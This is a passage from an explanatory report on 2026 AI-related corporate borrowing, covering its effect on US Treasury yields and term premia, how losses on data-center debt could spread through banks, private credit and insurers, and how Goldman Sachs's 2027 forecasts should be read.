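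Many investors also can't switch freely from Treasuries to corporate bonds. Yulia Alekseeva of MissionSquare Investments told Axios that the corporate market isn't deep enough to absorb a full move out of Treasuries, and that institutions face limits on how much credit risk they can take.

A more basic objection is that companies and governments don't share a fixed amount of money. Banks create deposits when they lend, and the money a company spends on a data center goes to builders and chip makers, who may put it into Treasuries. *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) makes this argument and cites a September Financial Times analysis, which found that the Treasury market was still growing faster than the corporate bond market. However, investors are willing to hold only a limited amount of long-term bonds, and the supply of workers and materials for building data centers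 is also limited. The other two explanations depend on those limits.

### More investment competing for savings

Total demand for savings depends more on how much companies invest than on how much they borrow. When Amazon pays for a data center with its own cash, it takes that money out of bank deposits or Treasury bills, where it was financing other borrowers. The four largest spenders plan capital expenditure of more than $700 billion in 2026, or roughly 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP). In BNN Bloomberg's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), a Reuters report, Thomas Urano of Sage Advisory compared spending on this scale to a federal stimulus package.

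If investment is pushing up yields, real yields, which exclude expected inflation, should rise. Investors can measure these using inflation-protected Treasuries, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Jonathan Hill, head of US inflation market strategy at Barclays, observed that real yields had risen in the bond selloff of May 2026 while long-term inflation expectations stayed fairly steady. He considered this consistent with an AI investment boom.

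An oil shock can also produce this pattern. If investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates enough to bring inflation back down, real yields rise while their long-term inflation forecasts hardly change. Hill's observation fits the AI explanation but doesn't rule out the war as the cause.

National accounts offer another test. A country's households, companies and government each either save more than they invest or draw on the savings of others, and foreign savings cover any overall shortfall. The economist Robin Brooks examines these balances in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026). During the technology boom around 2000, American companies outside finance went from net savers to net borrowers. They were still net savers in the first quarter of 2026, the latest in his data, while the government was borrowing heavily. Brooks therefore blames the budget deficit, rather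 than AI borrowing, for pushing up yields.

His data stop just before the largest change. Amazon and Alphabet began to run short of cash in the spring of 2026, and by the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet, Oracle and Meta had a combined shortfall of about $200 billion at an annual rate. That could noticeably reduce American companies' net saving, but it is only about a tenth of the federal deficit, which Ma reports was heading for $2 trillion in the fiscal year to September. Newer figures would therefore probably still show the government as a much larger drain on savings.

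Technology companies have not yet spent some of the money they borrowed. If Alphabet puts part of the money it raised in advance into Treasury bills, it is lending that money to the government for a few months at a time. Its bonds then add little to the total demand for savings, but they leave investors holding more long-term debt.

### Long bonds and the term premium

An investor with money to lend for ten years can buy a ten-year Treasury or buy a three-month bill and keep replacing it. The ten-year bond is riskier because its price falls if interest rates rise. The extra return investors want for that risk is the term premium:

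ten-year yield ≈ average short-term rate expected over ten years + term premium

Duration, a measure of interest-rate risk, is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. With a 5% coupon, a ten-year bond has a duration of about 7.7 and a thirty-year bond about 15.4, so $1 billion of thirty-year bonds carries about as much interest-rate risk as $2 billion of ten-year bonds.

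The hyperscalers prefer long-term debt. By late May they had sold more than 30% of the year's thirty-year dollar corporate bonds, about $32 billion, but only 13% of the ten-year ones, according to Karoui's note for the bond manager PIMCO, *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*.

In February, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated how much duration AI borrowing would add to the bond market. Their paper, *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, uses a Wall Street forecast of $300 billion of investment-grade AI bonds in 2026. Those bonds would have the same duration as up to $360 billion of ten-year bonds, or about an eighth of the duration the Treasury supplies. By June, Srini Ramaswamy had raised his estimate to roughly 15%, BNN Bloomberg reported. At the February ratio, $500 billion of such bonds would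 supply about a fifth as much duration as the Treasury, although AFP's $500 billion total probably includes shorter and riskier debt.

Loans can have the same effect through interest-rate swaps. Suppose a data-center owner borrows $1 billion from a private lender at a rate that changes every three months. To fix its costs, it agrees to pay a bank a fixed rate for ten years in exchange for the changing rate. The bank then gains or loses from rate changes much as the owner of a ten-year bond does, so it may sell Treasuries to protect itself. De Vere and colleagues cite market participants who thought such swaps had added the equivalent of $50 billion of ten-year bonds in the last quarter of 2025.

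AI bonds may also be replacing bonds sold by banks. Banks prefer to pay floating rates, so after selling a fixed-rate bond they usually enter a swap in which they receive a fixed rate and pay a floating one. The swap takes duration, or interest-rate risk, out of the market. If technology companies sell $10 billion of long bonds in place of $10 billion from banks, total bond sales don't change, but other investors bear more of this risk. The shift has probably begun, since financial companies' share of US corporate bond sales in 2026 was the lowest in at least ten years.

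The Dallas researchers looked for signs of the extra supply in market prices. More long-term debt of any kind should raise thirty-year yields relative to ten-year yields when the term premium rises. Extra Treasuries should also push Treasury yields up relative to swap rates, while extra swaps from data-center owners should push them down. The researchers found that the gap between ten- and thirty-year yields had become more sensitive to all three of their measures of the term premium, while the gap between thirty-year Treasury yields and swap rates had become less sensitive to two of them. This suggests the swaps are affecting prices, but the researchers did not estimate by how many basis points.

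Other borrowers have offset some of the new supply. Karoui found that, excluding the hyperscalers, thirty-year bonds made up less than 10% of US investment-grade sales, the lowest share in several years. The average duration of the main US bond indexes was still well below its post-pandemic peak. The Treasury has also relied more on short-term bills, according to TrendForce, and in August it announced larger purchases of its own long bonds than investors had expected.

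### War, the Federal Reserve and the deficit

The war with Iran raised energy prices and inflation, and investors began to expect higher rates from the Federal Reserve. The federal government owes $40 trillion and pays about $1 trillion a year in interest. Higher yields add to that bill, so the government has to borrow more, which can push yields up again. *Forget AI, debt has become the main character on Wall Street* (Ma, 2026) describes investors suddenly worrying in August about government debt they had ignored for years.

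Foreign central banks, traditionally buyers of Treasuries, had also become less willing to buy them, leaving more of the market to hedge funds, Axios reported. Hedge funds held a record 7% of all Treasuries at the end of 2025 but have since reduced their share, so other investors have had to buy more. The Fed found in its November stability report that hedge funds' borrowing relative to their own capital was the highest since its data began in 2013, according to 樊. Funds that buy with borrowed money may have to sell quickly when prices fall, which can make a jump in yields much sharper but is less likely to keep yields high for months.

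Yields were also rising in most other large rich economies. Tony Rodriguez of the investment firm Nuveen blamed global demand for capital, and AI companies have in fact borrowed in many currencies. But Brooks notes that long-term yields in many of these countries had been rising for several years, since well before the AI borrowing began.

The ten-year yield rose by about 51 basis points between February 27 and May 27, the first three months of the war. Karoui attributes 38 of these to higher expected short-term rates and 13 to a higher term premium. Deficits and uncertainty probably caused some of the rise in the term premium, but even if AI bonds had caused all of it, they would explain only a quarter of the total rise in the yield. Nobody can observe a term premium directly, however, and other models would divide the 51 points differently. AI investment could also have raised expected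 short-term rates by making the economy grow faster.

Most of the argument about AI concerns a later and larger rise in the ten-year yield, from about 4.6% before the Treasury's borrowing announcement in August to 5.34% around October 1. Comparing two-year and ten-year yields roughly shows what changed after August, because two-year yields depend mostly on what the Fed is expected to do soon. The autumn figures come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Treasury Yields Slide After Economic Data, 10-Year Hits 4.927%* (2026) and *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.46% After Jobs Data* (2026), and from 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026).

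| Date in 2026 | Two-year yield | Ten-year yield | Gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August announcement | About 4.2% | About 4.6% | About 40 |
| October 30 | 4.59% | 4.93% | 34 |
| Early November | 4.46% | 4.84% | 38 |
| December 3 | 4.86% | 5.07% | 22 |

Between August and December, ten-year yields rose by about 47 basis points and two-year yields by about 66. If heavy issuance of long bonds had been the main cause, ten-year yields should have risen more, so expected Fed rate rises explain the pattern more easily. The term premium may still have increased, because expectations that the Fed would raise rates and later cut them would otherwise have narrowed the gap between the two yields even more.

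The ten-year yield fell by about half a percentage point between its October peak and early November. In the last week of that fall, four technology companies sold $50 billion of bonds in dollars and €15 billion in euros. Investors knew much of this borrowing was coming, so prices probably already reflected it. Even so, the fall shows that other forces could easily outweigh the effect of AI borrowing on yields over a month.

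### Estimates of AI's share

Strategists at ING, a Dutch bank, attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They attributed about 70% of that fifth to expectations that AI will make the economy more productive and about 25% to companies selling more debt, so AI borrowing would explain about 5% of the total rise. They considered inflation and government deficits the main causes.

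The newspaper doesn't say how large a rise ING meant. If ING meant the 74-basis-point rise between early August and October 1, AI added about 15 basis points, roughly 10 from hopes for higher productivity and 4 from debt. In its summary of another note by Karoui, PIMCO similarly says that AI spending may be raising real rates but that there is "little evidence" that AI bonds are crowding out Treasuries.

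Brooks thought a fall in AI shares in the first week of November offered a way to check. Investors had begun to worry after the midterm elections that new rules would slow the building of data centers. In Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, he looked at the interest rate implied for a ten-year loan that starts in ten years. If a ten-year bond yields 5% and a twenty-year bond 5.4%, that rate is about

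1.054² / 1.05 − 1 ≈ 5.8%

The war and the Fed's next few decisions should have little effect on rates between 2036 and 2046, so this measure helps isolate long-run causes. Two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the rate for 2036 to 2046 didn't. Brooks concludes that investors are worried about government debt.

One of his readers, Brett Peck, objected that AI share prices have little to do with how much AI companies borrow. This is a good objection, because the companies sold many bonds that same week. The week is a better test of ING's larger component, the hope of higher productivity. If investors had lost some of that hope, distant rates should have fallen. But one week of trading is very weak evidence, and investors were worried about construction delays, which need not change their expectations for the 2040s.

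### A size check

The $500 billion is about 1.6% of 2026 US GDP, which is about $32 trillion. The federal government was on course to borrow about $2 trillion in the fiscal year to September, or an average of $1.5 trillion over nine months. AFP's total for AI borrowing is a third of that nine-month figure. This comparison slightly overstates AI's importance, because the $500 billion includes refinancing of older debt, while the deficit measures only new borrowing.

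AI borrowing has grown faster than the deficit, though, and a rise in yields has to come from something that changed. The deficit grew by about $200 billion, from about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2025. AFP's total for technology companies' borrowing in the first nine months of the year is roughly $340 billion higher than Bloomberg's $157 billion for 2025, but AFP probably counts more kinds of debt, so the true increase is smaller. Still, Brooks's comparison with the size of the deficit understates how much of the increase in borrowing came from AI.

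Economists have studied how government debt affects interest rates for decades. Published estimates for the United States mostly find that long-term rates rise by 2 to 4 basis points when government debt rises by one percentage point of GDP. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes the budget for Congress, is toward the lower end of that range. If AI debt had the same effect, $500 billion would add

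1.6 × 2 ≈ 3 to 1.6 × 4 ≈ 6 basis points

Five basis points is less than a tenth of the 74-basis-point rise between August and October, and close to the 4 basis points that ING's estimate implies. On a $400,000 mortgage, 5 basis points would cost $200 a year, and the full 74 would cost almost $3,000.

The effect would be larger if investors expected the borrowing to continue, because today's long-term yields depend partly on how much debt they expect later. Borrowing $500 billion a year for five years would add about 8% of GDP to debt, ignoring growth and repayments, and raise yields by about 16 to 31 basis points. If investors already expected this in October, bond prices would have reflected much of that effect by then.

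Company debt may also affect rates differently from government debt. Company bonds can default, which makes them imperfect substitutes for Treasuries, so a dollar of AI borrowing should raise Treasury yields by less than a dollar of government borrowing. AI borrowing also pays for equipment that may produce income, while much government borrowing pays for pensions, health care and wages. If data centers make the economy more productive, people may save less now because they expect to be richer, and other companies may want to invest more. Both would raise interest rates further, which ING's strategists think is already happening.

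Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave another reason to expect a larger effect when he called AI companies' bond sales "almost yield-agnostic", meaning that they hardly react to the interest rate. Normally, some companies postpone projects when rates rise, which limits the rise. If AI companies keep borrowing whatever the rate, rates have to go higher before home buyers and other businesses borrow less. Brooks points out that Bessent has an interest in this explanation because it draws attention away from the government's deficit.

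### Yields in early December

The ten-year yield closed at 5.07% on December 3, back above 5% but below its October peak, and the thirty-year yield closed at 5.42%. The real ten-year yield, measured by inflation-protected bonds, was 2.93%, about the same as the 2.9% reported at the start of October. Almost all of the fall in the ordinary yield since then had come from lower expected inflation, or from investors wanting less protection against it. AI investment, deficits and the Fed can all push up real yields, which were still well below the 4% they reached during the dot-com boom.

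Della Fave's prediction remains untested because neither the war nor the oil market has settled. Brent crude cost $95.75 a barrel on December 2, and traders expected at least three Fed rate rises by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026). He may be right that yields will stay high after the war, but the deficit would be a more likely reason than AI debt.

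On December 4 the government reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, while analysts had expected a gain of 92,000. The ten-year yield slipped to 5.04% during the day, according to RYT9's *บอนด์ยีลด์ร่วง หลังสหรัฐเผยจ้างงานวูบในเดือนพ.ย.* (2026). Analysts still expected the Fed to raise rates at its meeting the following week.

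## Who holds the debt and how losses could spread

Losses on AI bonds often reach ordinary savers. Mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and foreign investors own most US investment-grade corporate bonds. A worker whose retirement plan includes a broad bond fund probably lends to Alphabet and Oracle without knowing it, because such funds buy some debt from almost every large company.

According to Lichtenberg's account of the Fed's November report, developers borrow against leases with large technology companies, and high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (BDCs) hold the riskier parts of that debt. BDCs are funds, often listed on a stock exchange, that lend mainly to smaller American firms. They are part of private credit, in which funds and insurers lend directly to companies. Banks mostly provide construction loans and credit lines, which companies can draw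 on when they need cash.

| Type of debt | Main holders | What could make them sell |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds | Mutual funds, pension funds, insurers, foreign investors | Withdrawals by savers, or a rating cut to junk |
| Junk bonds | High-yield bond funds | Withdrawals by savers |
| Riskier project debt | Life insurers, BDCs, other private credit funds | Pressure from their own lenders, though few buyers exist |
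| Construction loans and credit lines | Banks | A wish to lend less to one tenant or industry |

Who loses first depends on the order of repayment. Take a data center that costs $1 billion. Banks lend $600 million and have first claim on the property. Private credit funds lend $250 million and come second, and the owners put in the remaining $150 million. If the project fails, the sale price decides how far the losses reach:

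| Sale price | Owners lose | Private credit funds lose | Banks lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $700 million | $150 million | $150 million | Nothing |
| $500 million | $150 million | $250 million | $100 million |

The private credit funds earn a higher interest rate because they take losses before the banks do. At a price of $700 million, they lose 60% of their money and the banks lose none.

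### Close to $1 trillion at the largest banks

The Fed estimates that the largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI finance. According to EconoTimes, this includes exposure to large technology firms, data-center developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities.

The banks would lose far less than $1 trillion if AI disappointed. Some of the exposure is to companies such as Microsoft, which could repay their banks from other businesses, and some is to utilities, which also sell power to homes. A bank's exposure normally includes credit lines that customers haven't used, so the banks may have lent much less than $1 trillion so far. But the figure leaves out smaller American banks and most lending by banks abroad.

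Loans to private credit vehicles are the hardest part to judge. Suppose a BDC owns $1 billion of loans, funded half by investors and half by banks. The loans would have to lose half their value before the banks lost anything. The banks are well protected, but they know less about the final borrowers than if they had lent to them directly. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that private credit lenders were deepening their ties with banks. It also found fewer weak banks in its stress test than two years earlier, though a sizable group remained.

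A rough calculation gives the scale of a bad outcome. If borrowers behind a fifth of the $1 trillion defaulted and the banks recovered 60% of their money, they would lose

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.4 = $80 billion

In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks lost more than $550 billion in a hypothetical severe recession and still had more than the required capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. An $80 billion loss is about a seventh of that $550 billion, but it would probably come with other losses because a collapse in AI spending could help cause a recession.

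### From a cut order to higher borrowing costs

Most officials worry more about how other investors would react to the first default than about the default itself. The likely sequence starts with an AI company that rents computing power.

Suppose the $1 billion data center earns $150 million a year in rent from an AI developer. Running it costs $30 million, and the operator owes its lenders $100 million in interest and repayments, which leaves $20 million. If the developer's sales disappoint and it cuts its order by a fifth, rent falls to $120 million while running costs barely change, and the operator is $10 million short.

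A take-or-pay contract would prevent this as long as the customer could afford to honor it. The operator might also find another tenant, which is easy when computing power is scarce but hard when the whole industry is cutting back. Many AI developers depend on investors for the money they spend. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 circular deals since 2023. The recipients got about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. If a recipient gets into trouble, its suppliers have to cut their revenue forecasts and write down their stakes, and the debt in those deals becomes less secure.

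The operator may now miss a payment. Project lenders often require a cash reserve that covers several months of payments, and they may agree to wait if they think the problem is temporary. A stronger company may also have guaranteed the rent or the value of the chips, as Nvidia has done for the Ohio campus. A guarantee protects the project's lenders but moves the loss to the guarantor. The Fed warned that large technology companies may absorb losses from weaker firms in this way, so they have more at risk than their balance sheets suggest. A company as profitable as Nvidia could easily cover the loss from one failed project, but dozens of failures at once would be much harder to absorb.

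If nobody covers the shortfall, lenders with similar loans have to reassess what their own are worth. Private loans rarely trade, so a fund's manager estimates their value, usually every quarter. Once a data center sells for $700 million instead of $1 billion, optimistic estimates for similar buildings are hard to defend. Suppose the BDC with $1 billion of loans has a fifth of them in data centers and marks those down by 30%. Its assets fall by $60 million to $940 million. It still owes banks $500 million, so its investors' stake falls 12%, from $500 million to $440 million.

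That loss hurts the BDC's investors but doesn't threaten the fund. When a BDC borrows more, US law generally requires its assets to be worth at least one and a half times its debt, in this case $750 million. Life insurers are even less likely to react, since American accounting rules let them value most bonds at roughly what they paid, as long as they expect repayment. But they have little capital to absorb defaults. If an insurer has $10 of capital for every $100 of assets, a 1% loss on those assets uses up a tenth of its capital. According to 樊, the Fed found that the largest life insurers' borrowing remained historically high relative to their capital.

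The chain becomes dangerous when investors ask for their money back. BDCs that are not listed on an exchange usually let investors withdraw only about 5% of the fund each quarter. This limit keeps the fund from having to sell loans quickly, but investors who need cash may sell something else, such as Alphabet bonds, which can then fall even though nothing has changed at Alphabet. This pressure had already begun by November, when, according to 樊, BDC prices had fallen, funds were limiting withdrawals, and investors were taking out more than they put in.

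Hedge funds can make the selling much worse because many invest with borrowed money. A fund with $1 billion of its own money and $9 billion of loans owns $10 billion of bonds. If their price falls by 1%, the bonds are worth $9.9 billion and the fund's own money shrinks to $900 million. To get back to owning bonds worth ten times its own money, it has to cut its holdings to $9 billion, so a $100 million loss leads to $900 million of sales. Those sales push prices down further, forcing other funds to sell too. EconoTimes reports that Barr described this risk in Milan and said banks should keep watching trading partners with large AI positions.

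Pension funds and insurers invest for the long term, so they can stop a sell-off by buying when prices look cheap. *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, recommends keeping pension funds out of speculative data-center securities and suggests making them sell what they already own. A ban on new purchases would protect retirees from losses, but forced sales during a fall in prices would turn some of the market's most patient holders into sellers.

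Companies that had no part in the default eventually pay more to borrow too. A neocloud that has to replace old debt may find no lender at a rate it can afford. Alphabet could wait to borrow because it raised money in advance, and it could also cut its spending. Treasury yields may fall as frightened investors buy government debt, which would offset part of the increase for other borrowers.

The October selloff in CoreWeave's bonds followed part of this sequence, although no missed payment set it off. Credit default swaps on other AI borrowers also became more expensive, and CoreWeave later temporarily gave up selling unsecured debt. But two weeks after the worst day, Microsoft could still borrow $25 billion, and spreads outside AI had barely moved. Buyers had become more selective about AI debt but had not left the corporate bond market. A default would be a harder test, because lenders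 would learn how much a failed data center sells for.

### Central banks' warnings and their evidence

In November 2025 Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said that more debt would mean larger losses if opinion turned against AI, according to Treasury Today. He was referring to borrowing that analysts expected at the time and that has since taken place.

In a survey in the Federal Reserve's November report, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked 23 people at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms in September and October to name the main risks to financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months. Twenty people (87%) named AI, and 12 named a broad fall in the prices of risky assets, the second most common answer. Ten people (50%) had named AI in the previous survey, in March and April, which had 20 participants according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks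 to the Financial System*.

The survey shows that concern about AI became much more common, but it doesn't measure the probability of a crisis. Someone who sees a 5% chance of trouble counts the same as someone who sees a 50% chance, so all 23 respondents could have named AI while thinking a crisis unlikely. The answers also cover more than debt. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists cyberattacks, complex financing and an earnings slowdown that drags down share prices. 樊 reports that AI was the most common answer, but respondents thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could do the most damage. The Fed says the answers are not its own view.

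In his Milan speech, *Some Potential Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Barr warned that opacity can worsen selloffs. He based the warning on the Fed's count of leases, contracts and guarantees, which supports his claim that the obligations are large and complicated but can't show how investors would behave. The October selloff, in which the shares of several AI companies fell along with CoreWeave's, is consistent with his concern.

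Barr also said that large cloud companies and chip makers had invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups. The sum is small relative to the investors' balance sheets, but the recipients depend on it and will eventually need enough paying customers to replace it. If AI returns disappoint, he expects the wider economy to suffer too, as companies invest less and households and businesses spend less. People who own no AI debt could then lose their jobs, even if banks stayed sound.

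The Bank of England also warned in September of the risk of a "sharper correction" in markets. In November it published its $4 trillion estimate of hyperscalers' potential exposure and warned that stress could spread through the links between companies. Like the Fed's $3 trillion, the estimate measures the amount at stake, not the likelihood of a loss. The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* describes a slower danger, that the AI build-out may cause lasting structural changes as well as mispriced assets. For example, a bank or insurer could end up with far more of its money in data centers than it planned, without any sudden fall in prices.

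Officials have found considerable strength as well. The Fed called the banking system sound and resilient in the same November report, and Barr said he was less worried about direct losses because the debt behind the AI boom was still limited and the largest banks had plenty of capital. Cloud companies' total investment and borrowing had not yet passed those of telecommunications companies in the cycle that began in 1995. Here are the Fed's main findings beyond AI, as 樊 summarizes them:

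| Area | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' capital | Near a record high | Large unrealized losses on fixed-rate assets |
| Funding | Pressure on bank deposits far below its 2022 peak | Investors withdrawing money from BDCs |
| Company debt | Slowly falling relative to GDP | Still in the top quarter of its historical range |
| Household debt | Below its historical median relative to GDP | Late payments on car loans well above their median |

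Rising Treasury yields increase banks' unrealized losses on the securities they hold. In May, the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector* showed that these losses were shrinking and that banks' equity had risen relative to their assets. Long-term yields have climbed since then, so the losses have probably grown again. They matter most if a bank has to sell the securities before they mature, as Silicon Valley Bank did in 2023.

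John Williams, president of the New York Fed, was more relaxed than Barr. He told Reuters in the summer that he was "not as worried" about the borrowing because companies with high earnings were doing it, and that he didn't see a bubble, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). The same article quotes Torsten Slok of Apollo, who compared data-center construction with the housing boom. The housing boom peaked at 6.6% of GDP, more than twice the share that data centers had reached. Williams's argument fits Microsoft and Alphabet much better than CoreWeave. It was also stronger in early August than in November, by which time Amazon's cash shortfall had grown to $35 billion a quarter.

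In Europe, the ECB concluded in November that banks had no material exposure to a fall in AI assets, though they could suffer through their links with funds and other lenders. It considered them well placed to absorb shocks because of their profits, capital and cash. The IMF also judged that markets had been resilient so far, helped by solid growth and company earnings. In April, the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) had described private credit as a growing weakness, but perhaps less urgent than government debt.

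### Whether trouble at Oracle would spread

Mark Malek of Siebert Financial also thinks trouble at Oracle could spread. Oracle is a plausible source of wider losses because it has very large debts and S&P rates it one step above junk.

Most of Oracle's debt is in widely held bonds. About $117 billion of them were in Bloomberg's investment-grade index in July, so insurers, pension funds and index funds must hold a large part. If the index is worth about $8 trillion, a fund that tracks it has roughly 1.5% of its money in Oracle's bonds. A default that cost bondholders 60 cents on the dollar would reduce the fund's value by about 0.9%. The fund loses around 7% when interest rates rise by one percentage point, so Oracle's default alone would be unlikely to ruin it.

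If a second rating agency cut Oracle to junk, forced sales of its bonds could spread more trouble than these figures suggest, even if Oracle kept paying its debts. Most of the buyers would be junk bond investors. The US junk bond market totals about $1.5 trillion, and Oracle's bonds would add about 8% to it. Ford had about $36 billion of bonds, less than a third as much as Oracle, when it lost its investment-grade ratings in March 2020. Junk bond funds would probably sell other bonds to make room for Oracle's, which would raise borrowing costs for neoclouds. But many investors may keep the downgraded bonds for a while, which would spread out the sales, and prices already reflect some of the risk.

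Banks are exposed to Oracle mostly through loans to the developers that build its data centers. These loans are not part of Oracle's $125 billion of debt. Banks are trying to sell data-center loans, including some tied to Oracle projects, according to *Fed governor flags $3.8 trillion in AI obligations while circular financing spreads* (Mark, 2026), a blog post that links to the Financial Times. If they succeed, an Oracle default would do less damage to banks and more to the funds and insurers that bought the loans. If they can't find buyers, they will remain heavily dependent on one tenant and may refuse to lend to other developers, even those with different customers.

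Malek is probably right that bad news about Oracle would raise borrowing costs for other AI companies. A chain of bank failures is much less likely because of who owns Oracle's bonds. A problem that began at OpenAI, a customer of both Oracle and CoreWeave, could also easily be blamed on Oracle. If OpenAI stopped paying, CoreWeave's lenders would have reason to worry even if Oracle could still pay its own debts.

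## Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2027 and what it assumes

Goldman Sachs's figure of $1.2 trillion for 2027 was almost certainly a forecast of technology companies' capital expenditure, not their borrowing. Its forecast of the same companies' bond sales was about a third as large. AFP gave the figure right after its $500 billion borrowing total, writing that Goldman expected "a further ramp-up in 2027, to $1.2 trillion", which reads as if borrowing would more than double.

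### What Goldman forecast

Eleven days before AFP's article, Bloomberg reported on a note by Goldman strategists led by Ryan Hammond. According to the Arabic version, الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026), the strategists expected Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, up from about $800 billion in 2026. The Wall Street consensus was $1.1 trillion. The five companies would borrow $1.2 trillion only if they funded all of this spending with debt, but their businesses brought in $543 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Reuters data cited by Xinhua.

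In July, Goldman forecast that the five companies would sell about $400 billion of investment-grade bonds worldwide in 2027, equal to 35% of their capital expenditure (中财网, *高盛预测2027年科技巨头AI投资35%靠债务*, 2026). The forecast covers gross sales, without subtracting repayments of old debt. It excludes leases, off-balance-sheet debt shared with partners, and borrowing by other AI companies.

Amanda Lynam, Goldman's head of credit strategy research, expected $300 billion of project finance and data-center deals in 2027 on top of the hyperscalers' own bonds. She gave the forecast in a podcast recorded on August 3, Goldman Sachs' *How AI debt is reshaping the credit market* (2026), and said the bank had counted nearly $500 billion of AI-related debt so far that year. AFP's unsourced $500 billion may come from that count. If so, the figure was two months old by October.

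Two other estimates from Goldman are easy to confuse with these. In September, Jeffrey Papai, who trades corporate bonds at the bank, estimated that hyperscalers and chip makers would sell about $340 billion of bonds in 2027, according to 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site. He called this his own rough extrapolation, not an official forecast. In December, Goldman Sachs Asset Management, which invests clients' money, said AI-related debt sales could exceed $600 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Investors Urged To Remain Selective In 2027* (2026).

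| Amount | Forecaster at Goldman | What it covers in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion | Hammond's team | Capital expenditure of the five hyperscalers |
| About $400 billion | Credit strategists | The five hyperscalers' investment-grade bonds in all currencies |
| $300 billion | Credit strategists | Project finance and data-center deals |
| About $340 billion | Papai, unofficially | Bonds of hyperscalers and chip makers, apparently in dollars |
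| More than $600 billion | Goldman Sachs Asset Management | AI-related debt; the year is apparently 2027 |

A figure of $740 billion of AI debt for 2027 also circulated in early November, but it is unclear who produced it. It is plausible as a broad total, because Lynam's two forecasts add up to $700 billion and $40 billion of bonds from chip makers would make up the difference. It can't be a downward revision of the $1.2 trillion figure, which didn't measure debt.

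A total of $740 billion in 2027 would also mean much slower growth than AFP's report suggested. The Federal Reserve's count is on pace to pass $800 billion in 2026, so by that measure $740 billion would be a decline.

### How to build a forecast

The usual method starts with what the companies plan to spend and subtracts every source of money other than debt:

borrowing = capital expenditure − operating cash available for it − share sales − spending covered by leases + old debt to be replaced

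Available operating cash is the operating cash left after dividends, share buybacks and acquisitions. Leases reduce borrowing only if the spending forecast includes the leased buildings and equipment. The table applies the formula to an imaginary group of companies.

| $ billion | Base case | Spending 10% higher | Spending 10% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 1,000 | 1,100 | 900 |
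| Operating cash available | −700 | −700 | −700 |
| Share sales | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Covered by leases | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Old debt to be replaced | +50 | +50 | +50 |
| New borrowing | 200 | 300 | 100 |

If the other sources of money stay the same, debt has to cover any change in spending. Spending is five times as large as borrowing, so a 10% change in spending changes borrowing by 50%. If spending were 10% higher and operating cash 10% lower, the group would have to borrow $370 billion, 85% more than in the base case.

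Goldman's credit strategists used a simpler method, estimating that the hyperscalers would use bonds to pay for 27% of their capital expenditure in 2025, about 33% in 2026 and 35% in 2027. Lynam said estimating a share seemed more reasonable than forecasting a fixed dollar amount because analysts kept raising their spending forecasts. But a fixed share makes borrowing look steadier than it is. If spending rises by 10%, borrowing rises by only 10% if the companies also find 10% more cash elsewhere. If they find no extra cash, the additional $120 billion of spending has to come from debt, and bond sales rise by 30%, from $400 billion to $520 billion.

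Small differences in assumptions can greatly change forecasts of free cash flow for 2027. Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion that year and turn positive by 2029. *Le développement de l'IA coûte si cher* forecasts minus $125 billion for the five companies in 2027. The gap of about $75 billion is less than 7% of the consensus forecast for spending. A modest disagreement about growth in operating cash could produce a gap of about the same size. At their pace in the first nine months of 2026, the five companies take in about $724 billion of operating cash a year. Growth of 30% would bring that to $941 billion in 2027, and growth of 20% to $869 billion, a difference of $72 billion.

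Even the larger of these deficits is only half of the $400 billion of bonds Goldman expects. The companies also need money for dividends and for stakes in AI developers, and they borrow well ahead of their spending. In the first nine months of 2026 their capital expenditure exceeded their operating cash by only $14 billion, but by early August they had sold $194 billion of bonds. They also sold a lot of shares, and cnyes' *人工智慧領域高達五千億美元的借貸狂潮正在與Uncle Sam爭奪債券買家* (2026) puts their combined stock and bond sales at $302 billion by July 22. A forecaster therefore has to guess how much money managers want to hold in reserve, which can't be worked out from their published spending plans.

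Repayments matter much less, because Papai found that hyperscalers and chip makers have only about $45 billion of debt maturing in 2027 and 2028 together. Their gross and net borrowing will therefore be nearly the same, unlike at large banks, which replace a lot of old debt every year. Investors often put the money from a maturing bank bond into the bank's next one, but most buyers of new AI bonds will have to find the money elsewhere.

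### Checking Papai's sum

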